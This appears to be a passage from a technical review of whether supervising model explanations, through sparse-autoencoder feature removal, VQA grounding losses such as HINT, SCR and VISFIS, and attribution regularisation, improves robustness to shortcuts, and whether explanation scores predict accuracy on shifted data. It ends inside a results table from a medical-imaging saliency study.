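A mask on the input works badly for a shortcut like a writer's gender, which can show in names, pronouns and many other details. Some recent methods therefore let people judge the features inside a model. They rely on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

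$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly it is active. Ideally, a person can tell what each feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features in a procedure called SHIFT. As *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique on the Alignment Forum, summarises it, the procedure has four steps:

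1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy, using a version of integrated gradients.
2. Have a person look at each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still removed.

The test case was Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies used to predict a person's profession. In the training data, gender is a shortcut for profession. Some of the most influential features responded to terms from medicine or academia, which a person would keep. Others detected the word "he" or female names. Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with individual neurons but could not interpret what activated them, so for that comparison they had to choose neurons automatically, using balanced data in which gender does not predict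 profession. SHIFT doesn't need such data, which is an advantage for a developer who has only the biased set.

The results depend on the quality of the autoencoder. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), researchers replaced a general autoencoder with one specialised for the subject matter, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. They chose which features to remove by trying different numbers of them on balanced data, so this result doesn't show that people would have chosen equally well. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compare autoencoders by measuring how well each one allows a shortcut to be removed. Finding the important features can be slow in large models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster method that needs fewer features than SHIFT on the same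 biographies.

Critics on the Alignment Forum consider Bias in Bios too simple to validate SHIFT. They argue that SHIFT succeeds there by removing features tied to particular words. If removing features for pronouns and names is enough, then deleting those words from the biographies might work nearly as well, without any need to look inside the model. A harder test would use a shortcut that can't be removed by deleting a list of words.

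Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes features while a language model is learning a new task, whereas SHIFT removes them after a classifier has learned to use them. People first identify directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, training then replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (v^\top h)\,v$, which removes the component along $v$. The model has to learn the task without using that direction, even if the training data would have rewarded using the concept.

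*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar idea to ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. During fine-tuning, the researchers blocked either features related to mortality, which matter for the task, or the same number of features related to artefacts in the records. Blocking the artefacts improved both measures of performance, and blocking the mortality features lowered both, so the improvement doesn't come from adding an autoencoder or from blocking features in general. But this is a weak control, because a model will do worse without information it needs. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen features would show more clearly whether the improvement depended on the judgement about which features were artefacts.

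## Do the gains come from the human annotations?

Explanation supervision can raise accuracy on new data even if the model learns nothing from the annotations. The added loss may, for example, keep the model from fitting the training data so closely, as weight decay does. A random-supervision control tests for such effects by repeating the training with meaningless masks in place of the human annotations. If the gain remains, the content of the annotations did not cause it.

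The best-known use of this control is in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, such as "What is the man eating?"

### A test that changes the usual answers

A question's wording often makes one answer likely. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) points out that in one training set, about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can therefore score well on that set without using the picture.

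In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built a test called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", to expose such models. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their opening words and answer, then put each group entirely into the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of images. On the second version, a model given only the question scored 16.0%, compared with 43.0% on the original dataset. The winner of a 2016 competition dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%.

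The usual training answer to a kind of question is hardly ever right in this test, so a model gains just by relying less on usual answers. Suppose "no" was four times as common as "yes" in training, and the evidence in a picture favours "yes" by 3 to 1. A model that combines the two gets odds of 3 to 4 for "yes" and answers "no". If it stops using the training frequencies, the odds are 3 to 1 and it answers "yes", even though its use of the picture hasn't changed. The same change would lower accuracy on data where "no" is still the usual answer.

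### Two methods that seemed to improve grounding

Two methods from 2019 used annotations to improve a model's grounding, which means its reliance on the parts of the image that matter to the question. Both start from a model called UpDn, in which an object detector first divides the image into regions and describes each with a vector $v_i$. Both measure how sensitive an answer $a$ is to a region by adding up the gradients of the answer's score:

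$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ij}}.$$

The first method is HINT, from Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*. Its annotations come from people who uncovered parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question, and they cover about 6% of the data. HINT ranks the regions once by human importance and once by their sensitivity for the right answer $a^*$. For every pair $(r', r)$ that the two rankings put in a different order, it adds a penalty:

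$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r', r)} \big|S(a^*, v_{r'}) - S(a^*, v_r)\big|.$$

Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, needs only a set $I$ of regions that probably include the relevant one. Its first loss asks that at least one region in $I$ matter more to the right answer than the regions outside it:

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i \in I} \sum_{j \notin I} \max\big(S(a^*, v_j) - S(a^*, v_i),\, 0\big).$$

The second loss deals with models that connect the right region with the wrong answer. In one example, the man is eating a banana, but the model says "hot dog" because that answer was more common in training. SCR takes the region $v^*$ in $I$ that best meets the first requirement, and the set $B$ of wrong answers that the model prefers to the right one. It then minimises

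$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big),$$

where $w(a)$ is larger for answers further in meaning from the right one.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and SCR reached 49.5% using regions taken from people's written explanations. Both papers credited better grounding, but some of their own results suggested another cause. SCR still reached 48.5% without human explanations, when it picked regions by matching detected objects to nouns in the question and answer. HINT's gain came mostly from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy rose only from 43.0% to 45.9% on open questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. A model that stops favoring the usual answer should improve most on yes/no questions, because only one other answer is left.

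### The same gains from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) reran both methods with meaningless annotations in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In one version, they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In another, they gave each region a fixed random score, and in a third they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracies over five runs. VQAv2 is the original dataset, in which the usual answers stay the same.

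| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
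| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Zero loss on a fixed 1% of the data | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Each method works about equally well on the VQA-CP test whatever regions it uses. The largest difference between human and meaningless regions is 0.2 points, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the versions of either method.

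The versions also tend to get the same questions right. HINT with human regions and HINT with meaningless regions were both right or both wrong on 89.7–91.9% of test questions, and the range for SCR was 89.5–92.0%. Versions of HINT with meaningless regions matched each other more often, on 93.9–96.9% of questions. So the human regions changed some results but did not make more answers right.

The human regions also improved grounding somewhat more than the meaningless ones did. Shrestha and colleagues called a correct answer properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant regions. Even with the human regions, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded.

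Shrestha and colleagues propose that both methods work by making the model worse at its training task, so that it relies less on how often each answer occurred. This fits the other two columns of the table. Under HINT and SCR, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points on the training set and by 3 to 5 points on VQAv2, where the usual answers still help.

To test the idea, they dropped the annotations and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether it is right or wrong:

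$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A^*) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0).$$

Here $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, $A^*$ contains the correct scores, BCE is the cross-entropy for yes/no decisions, and $\lambda$ is 1. The model reached 48.9% with this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the data, about the same as with HINT or SCR, and 48.2% with it applied to all the data.

This is strong evidence that the annotations are unnecessary on VQA-CP, but it doesn't explain how the forgetting happens. If an answer's correct score is $t$ on average for a given input, the loss is lowest when the model predicts $t/(1+\lambda)$, which is half of $t$ here. A model that reached this minimum on all the data would halve all its scores without changing their order, so it would give the same answers. The gain must therefore depend on the path training takes toward the minimum, or on training stopping before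 it gets there.

### A method that passes the control

Ying and colleagues addressed this challenge with VISFIS, which adds four objectives to the usual loss. Let $e$ be the annotation of relevant regions and $\tilde e$ the model's attributions, scaled to length 1. Let $x_e$ be the input with only the relevant regions kept and $x_u$ the input with only the irrelevant ones kept. A constant vector replaces the removed regions.

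- Sufficiency, $\text{CrossEnt}(f(x_e), y)$, asks for the right answer when the model sees only the relevant regions.
- Uncertainty, $\text{KL}(U \,\|\, f(x_u))$, asks the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it sees only irrelevant regions. $U$ is the even distribution, and KL measures how far the model is from it.
- Invariance, $\|\tilde e_u\|_1$, adds up the size of the attributions on irrelevant regions, so it is a relative of Ross and colleagues' penalty.
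- Alignment, $-\cos(e, \tilde e)$, rewards attributions that point in the same direction as the annotation.

The uncertainty objective is also close to Ross and colleagues' loss, which penalises the gradient of the summed log probabilities. With $K$ possible answers, the objective equals $-\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, which contains the same sum. VISFIS removes the relevant regions and controls this sum directly, so it does not depend on the gradient at one point.

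The researchers tested VISFIS on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks. GQA has photographs, and the program that generated each question also identifies the relevant objects. VQA-HAT is the only one whose annotations record where people looked. The researchers split each dataset into a familiar part and a shifted part, putting 80% of each group of questions in one and 20% in the other. This shift is milder than the one in VQA-CP, which puts each group entirely in one part. The results for UpDn were as follows.

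| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random feature dropping | 71.7% | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 71.5% | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VISFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VISFIS, random supervision | 69.7% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

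VISFIS did better than every alternative on all three shifted test sets, and the gain disappeared when random annotations replaced the human ones. VISFIS also raised accuracy on familiar data, which would not happen if the model were only forgetting the usual answers. HINT and SCR no longer gave a reliable improvement, perhaps because forgetting those answers helps less when the shift is milder.

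But the gap between VISFIS and its random version overstates what the annotations contribute. On CLEVR-XAI, the random version did worse than ordinary training, so the random masks hurt performance. This is probably due to the sufficiency objective, which trains the model to answer without seeing the object the question is about when a fixed random mask hides that object. Random feature dropping, which hides a new random selection of regions each time and uses no annotations, is a fairer comparison. It accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points that VISFIS gained, leaving 4.7 for the rest of the method.

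The researchers also randomised the annotations for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI and kept the correct annotations for the other three. Accuracy on shifted data fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random sufficiency masks, 39.6% with random alignment and 41.9% with random uncertainty masks, but was 44.2% with random invariance masks. The invariance objective, which is the most similar to the original gradient penalty, therefore worked just as well with meaningless masks, at least alongside the other three. Some or all of the 2.1 points it added when used alone may be a general effect of smaller gradients.

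The size of the gain varied too. When Ying and colleagues divided CLEVR-XAI into familiar and shifted parts in three other ways, VISFIS improved shifted accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.4 points. With LXMERT, a stronger model already trained on a large collection of images and text, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was 1.1 points, from 73.8% to 74.8%. Random supervision lowered that model's accuracy to 71.8%. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations come from people, VISFIS beat random feature dropping by 1.9 points. The annotations contribute something, but the largest gain comes from computer-generated scenes with perfect masks.

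### Could flawed inputs and tests hide the benefit?

Annotations can't help much if the model never receives the objects they point to. The models in these experiments receive only an object detector's description of the picture, and the detector may miss an object or misidentify it. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the training questions in GQA came with complete and correct descriptions of the relevant objects.

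The annotations also became less precise when they were converted into training signals. The usual procedure marks a detected object as relevant if it overlaps with the annotated area. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 also matched the annotation in content. Supervision therefore often taught models to rely on the wrong objects.

To correct this, the researchers described each object by its name, attributes and position, and added missing or wrongly identified objects to the training data. They left the test inputs alone, but also reported accuracy on the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. These are the accuracies of UpDn on such questions in the shifted test:

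| Training | Objects as detected | Completed objects, matched by place | Completed objects, matched by place and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding method | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Attention supervision | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| VISFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

With the objects as detected, HINT and attention supervision lowered accuracy, and VISFIS added only 1.7 points. With completed objects and exact matching, all four methods helped, and VISFIS added 6.3 points. The last two columns differ only in how accurate the annotations are, so comparing them is a milder version of the random-supervision control. Every method did better with the more accurate annotations, but for HINT and SCR the difference was less than a point. A run with random regions would be needed to tell how much of their remaining gain comes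 from the annotations.

Completing the training objects raised accuracy by 6.6 points, more than any grounding method added afterwards. The correction did not work everywhere. With LXMERT, HINT lowered accuracy on these questions even after the correction. On VQA-HAT, better grounding did not consistently lead to better answers. Reich and Schultz could not say why, because VQA-HAT's images have sparser annotations and its questions often require common sense.

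Their second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), argues that the tests are flawed as well. A model should be able to answer a grounding test correctly only by relying on the relevant objects, and none of the four shifted tests they checked came close to ensuring this. On their GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers did not depend on the relevant objects in the right way. On VQA-CP the share was about 72%. Some of these answers may rest on legitimate evidence that the annotations leave out, but the shares are so large that accuracy on such tests is a weak measure of grounding.

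They therefore built a stricter test, GQA-AUG. It takes questions whose answer is the name of an object and changes that object in the model's input, leaving the question the same. If the answer was "cat", for example, the description of the cat is replaced with that of a dog or a bird, which becomes the right answer. UpDn scored 16.3% on the changed inputs after ordinary training and 64.4% after training with completed objects. On the original inputs, the two versions scored 40.1% and 41.7%, so the usual kind of test would have missed almost all of the difference.

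This is good evidence that grounding can matter a lot, and that tests like VQA-CP are poor at detecting it. But it doesn't support the original claims about HINT and SCR, because the improvement on GQA-AUG comes from correcting the training inputs, without any loss term on the model's explanations. Shrestha and colleagues' result also still holds, because random regions produced the gains on the same test that had been used as evidence for both methods.

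### When only the explanation changes

Supervision could also change a text classifier's attributions without changing which words it relies on, as may have happened with the trained explainer UNIREX. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by supervising one attribution method and then examining the classifier with others. If the classifier relies more on the words people highlighted, the other methods should show it too.

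They trained classifiers on short film reviews with highlighted words, using the same mean absolute error loss as Joshi and colleagues. The first version supervised attention in the top layer, which shows only how that layer combines what the lower layers have computed. The second version supervised attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much each input word contributes. The third version supervised the gradient times the input. They used DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network, only as a check.

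The first three columns of figures below give the AUC for highlighted words in familiar reviews, which is the chance that an attribution ranks a highlighted word above one that isn't highlighted. The last two give F1 on unseen data, averaged over 15 runs. "Joint" training adds the explanation loss to the ordinary loss, as is usual. "Constrained" training minimises the ordinary loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the researchers could reach.

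| Training | Attention | Rollout | DecompX | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.575 | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Attention, joint | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.578 | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Rollout, joint | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.574 | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Attention, constrained | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.568 | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Rollout, constrained | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 89.6% | 92.4% |
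| Gradient × input, constrained | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.648 | 75.8% | 89.0% |

Joint supervision of attention more than doubles the AUC for attention and improves accuracy on unseen reviews. But rollout and DecompX hardly change, and an analysis of each layer showed that supervision had affected only the top one. By that layer, a word's position already carries information from the rest of the review, so the top layer can attend to the highlighted word "wonderful" while picking up information there that came from other words.

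Selvaraju and colleagues had found a similar problem with images. Supervising UpDn's attention left its accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.4%, and they argued that later layers need not use the regions the model attends to. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the output had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention and 0.48 with gradients.

Joint supervision of rollout also improved accuracy slightly, although it barely changed even the rollout scores. Under strict supervision of rollout, all the attribution methods showed the classifier relying more on the highlighted words, but accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. The better accuracy under joint training must therefore have a cause other than greater reliance on those words. Ferreira and colleagues observe that it comes largely from fewer runs generalising badly. On long film reviews, supervising attention reduced the standard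 deviation across runs from 4.4 to 2.4 points. They also could not use how well the attributions matched the highlights to predict which classifiers would do best on new reviews.

A moderate increase in reliance on the right words might still help. The constrained classifiers had to concentrate almost exclusively on the highlighted words, and a word like "not" or "but" may matter even if nobody highlighted it. The experiments also cover only one task and one pre-trained model, so it is too early to conclude that relying on the right words is harmful. *CAMAL* (2026), which supervises attention in image models with segmentation masks, reports more faithful attention and better agreement with the masks, but the improvement in accuracy was modest and depended on the context.

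### What a sound control must include

The basic control repeats the whole training run with meaningless annotations and keeps everything else the same, including the number of training steps and the amount of tuning. The meaningless masks should resemble the real ones in size and number. Swapping masks between images achieves this, but giving every region a random score does not. If a method has several objectives, each needs its own random version, as the invariance objective of VISFIS shows.

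Because random masks can do harm, a method should also beat the best training without annotations. Candidates include random feature dropping, the zero loss, and well-chosen weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues suspect explains much of what earlier methods achieved.

Judging these comparisons takes more than accuracy on one shifted test. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, since a model that has learned to use the image should not get much worse at its training task. A test with the same answer frequencies as the training data would also reveal this kind of decline. To find out whether the model's reasons have changed, researchers need an attribution method that they did not supervise, or a test like GQA-AUG that changes the relevant object and checks whether the answer changes to match.

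Even if the annotations matter, a loss on explanations may not be the best way to use them. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) compares its attribution loss with two simpler methods that use the same object masks only to alter the training images. One of them randomly replaces the background with a uniform colour. Averaged over six combinations of dataset and model, accuracy was 68.6% with the attribution loss, about one point higher than with the simpler methods (67.6% and 67.4%). Accuracy was measured on ordinary validation images, not under a shift.

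A developer also has to decide whether to pay for annotations or for more data. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) compares the two for a loss that penalises differences between a model's heat maps and the regions people found important. To match models trained with this loss, ordinary training needed 2.4 times as much data for detecting fake irises and 6.1 times as much for chest X-rays. For detecting computer-generated faces, more data could not effectively replace the annotations. These figures measure the benefit of the whole method. Repeating the runs with meaningless maps in place of the human ones would show how much of that benefit depends on where people looked.

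## Do explanation scores predict accuracy on new data?

Explanation scores could help developers choose between models even if training on the scores doesn't help. Suppose a developer has several trained models that all do well on the test set, but no data from the place where the chosen model will run. If models that rely on the right features stay more accurate after a distribution shift, the developer could score each model's explanations on existing data and choose the model with the best score.

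To test this, researchers measure many models' explanation scores and accuracy on familiar data, then their accuracy on shifted data. Developers already know a model's accuracy on familiar data, so the explanation score is worth computing only if it improves on a prediction made from that accuracy alone. A correlation between explanation scores and accuracy on shifted data isn't enough to show this. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the two may be correlated only because both rise with accuracy on familiar data.

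### Why ordinary accuracy is hard to beat

That prediction is often extremely good. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

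Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts about ten times as much as going from 60% to 61%. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy on new data that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | CIFAR-10.2, a second collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
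| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a second collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Other wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy can be much lower on new data than on familiar data, but models mostly keep their order. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies. An explanation score can therefore help only by predicting how far a model lies above or below that line. On ImageNet-V2 there is almost nothing left to predict, because those distances make up only 0.4% of the variation.

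The pattern is surprising if shortcuts are common. A model that relies more on a shortcut should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it after the shift, which would make the line slope downwards.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Accuracy on familiar hospitals is of little use for choosing between such models, so an explanation score could help most on datasets like this one.

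Sometimes models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point out that a developer who selects models by familiar accuracy will then miss the ones that do best on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and irrelevant features that the model can use to fit them. In their experiments with coloured digits, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. It was also negative on satellite images with wrong labels, but stayed positive if they stopped training before the models had fitted those labels.

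Two further papers argue that standard benchmarks make the upward line look more general than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the line. They conclude that these benchmarks probably don't test reliance on shortcuts, although researchers use them to do so.

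In the other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for subsets of a given size where models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. For one task, telling whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total.

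A model can be more accurate than another on the new data overall but less accurate on most of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weaker model gets 70% of the subset and 40% of the remaining images right, and a stronger model gets 68% and 60%. Because the subset makes up 77% of the images, the weaker model's overall accuracy is $0.77 \times 70 + 0.23 \times 40 = 63.1\%$ and the stronger one's is 66.2%.

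A search through so many images could turn up a negative correlation by chance. To rule this out, the researchers selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. For the chest X-rays, the conclusion held when the two sets had different architectures, although the strength of the correlation changed. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the negative correlation isn't just due to difficult or mislabelled images. Some benchmarks have no large subset with a clearly negative correlation. In PACS, where models have to recognise objects in sketches, the largest had 250 of 3,929 images.

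The researchers usually can't name the shortcut responsible, so their evidence for shortcuts is indirect. But the finding matters for evaluating explanation scores, because a score that failed to predict accuracy on the whole X-ray collection might still predict which models do badly on the 55,000 images where models with better ordinary accuracy tend to do worse.

### Right-reason metrics across a hundred models

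The most direct test of explanation scores comes from Ying and colleagues, who built VISFIS. They computed three right-reason metrics on familiar data, using the annotations of which image regions are relevant to each question:

- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it sees only the relevant regions.
- Uncertainty is the average probability the model gives its answer when it sees only irrelevant regions. Lower is better, since nothing in those regions supports any answer.
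- Invariance is how often the model's answer from the relevant regions stays the same when the researchers add irrelevant ones. They tried three random selections for each question.

Their main set consisted of UpDn models trained on the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-XAI. In each of 10,000 rounds, they fitted a formula to 90 models to predict shifted accuracy from the available scores. They applied the formula to 10 other models and correlated its predictions with the true accuracies. Testing on other models matters because adding scores to the formula never worsens its fit to the first group, even if the added scores are noise. They repeated the study on three smaller sets of 45 models each, fitting to 40 and testing on 5. The table shows the average correlations on the models left out of the fit.

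| Scores used | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| Invariance | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.530 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| Familiar accuracy | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| Familiar accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| Familiar accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
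| Familiar accuracy and all three right-reason metrics | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Everything | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.768 |

No right-reason metric alone predicts accuracy on new data nearly as well as familiar accuracy does. Adding all three metrics to familiar accuracy makes the prediction slightly worse in three of the four sets and slightly better in the fourth, GQA. Adding the model's average confidence instead works at least as well in GQA and clearly better in the main set, and it needs no annotations. But confidence isn't reliable either, since adding it lowers the correlation for LXMERT.

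A drop on held-out models can mean that the metrics carry no information, or that the formula had too few models to learn how to use it. Ying and colleagues also report how well each formula fits the models it was fitted to, which helps to tell these apart. In the main set, adding the right-reason metrics raises that correlation only from 0.870 to 0.874. Squaring the correlations gives a rough measure of variation explained, so the metrics account for

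$$\frac{0.874^2 - 0.870^2}{1 - 0.870^2} \approx 3\%$$

of what familiar accuracy leaves unexplained. In a linear fit to 90 models, three columns of random numbers would account for about as much on average. By the same calculation, confidence accounts for 29%. So in the main set there was room for another score to help, and the right-reason metrics did not fill it.

The results for the smaller sets are less clear. For GQA, the metrics account for about 22% of the unexplained variation in the fitted models, compared with the roughly 8% expected from random numbers. Some of that may be real information. But many of the 40 models repeat the same training method with a different random seed, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent models would.

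The choice of models also affects how far the result extends. The models differed in their random seeds and training objectives, and some of the objectives directly reward a good score on one of the metrics. For example, training models to give the same answer when irrelevant regions were added raised invariance from 77.9% to 93.1%, but shifted accuracy fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. Training for uncertainty cut confidence on irrelevant regions from 55.2% to 4.2% but raised shifted accuracy by only 1.5 points. It also cut sufficiency from 48.8% to 10.8%, which made the models nearly useless when they saw only the relevant regions. A metric probably predicts shifted accuracy less well once training has targeted it, so the correlations might be higher among models that weren't trained this way.

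The shift also doesn't match the three metrics, which all concern the model's use of image regions. It changes how often each answer goes with a question's opening words. A shift in the images, such as new backgrounds, would have been a more natural test of whether attention to the right regions improves accuracy on new data.

Plausibility was no better for comparing models. The correlation between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy was 0.14 ± 0.19. So a score can be nearly useless for ranking models even if it helps to judge single answers, as plausibility did when explanations were faithful.

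### Better accuracy with worse maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared explanation scores with accuracy on medical images. They started from the common assumption that if a model generalises well, its heat maps will highlight the relevant anatomy. If so, training that improves either the heat maps or generalisation should improve both.

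They trained an 18-layer image network in six ways: ordinary training, Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, and four methods that use a mask $m$, which is 1 on the relevant region and 0 elsewhere.

GradMask also penalises gradients outside the region, but it uses the difference between the two classes' raw scores $z_0$ and $z_1$:

$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\Big\|(1-m)\odot\frac{\partial |z_0 - z_1|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2.$$

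Unlike the older penalty, this one doesn't shrink when the model is unsure. In the earlier two-feature model, the gradient of the raw-score difference with respect to the shortcut has size $|w_2| = 3$ however confident the model is.

ActDiff does not use attributions at all. It makes a copy $\tilde x$ of each image in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's internal representations $h$ of the two:

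$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\|h(\tilde x) - h(x)\|_2.$$

The adversarial method has a similar aim. It trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trains the first to make them indistinguishable. The simplest method, masked training, trains on the shuffled copies and tests on whole images.

The researchers scored each map by selecting its n highest-rated pixels, where n is the number of pixels in the relevant region, and computing the IoU between the selected pixels and that region. They scored maps from input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and trained each network ten times with different random seeds.

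The first experiment used artificial images, and the task was to tell whether each contained one or two small crosses. The position of a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training and the opposite answer in testing. Ordinary networks relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to use the crosses. The two gradient penalties also kept networks from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across all runs, networks with higher overlap had higher AUC, consistent with the assumption. Masked training was an exception even here, since those networks generalised well although their maps still highlighted the box.

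The X-ray tasks used real images with an artificial correlation. In the site task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 90% of those without it came from the other. In the view task, networks had to recognise pneumonia, which was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front). The test set reversed both correlations. A rule that used only the collection or the view would have an AUC of 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set. The overlaps below are for input gradients.

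| Training | Site task, AUC | Site task, overlap | View task, AUC | View task, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
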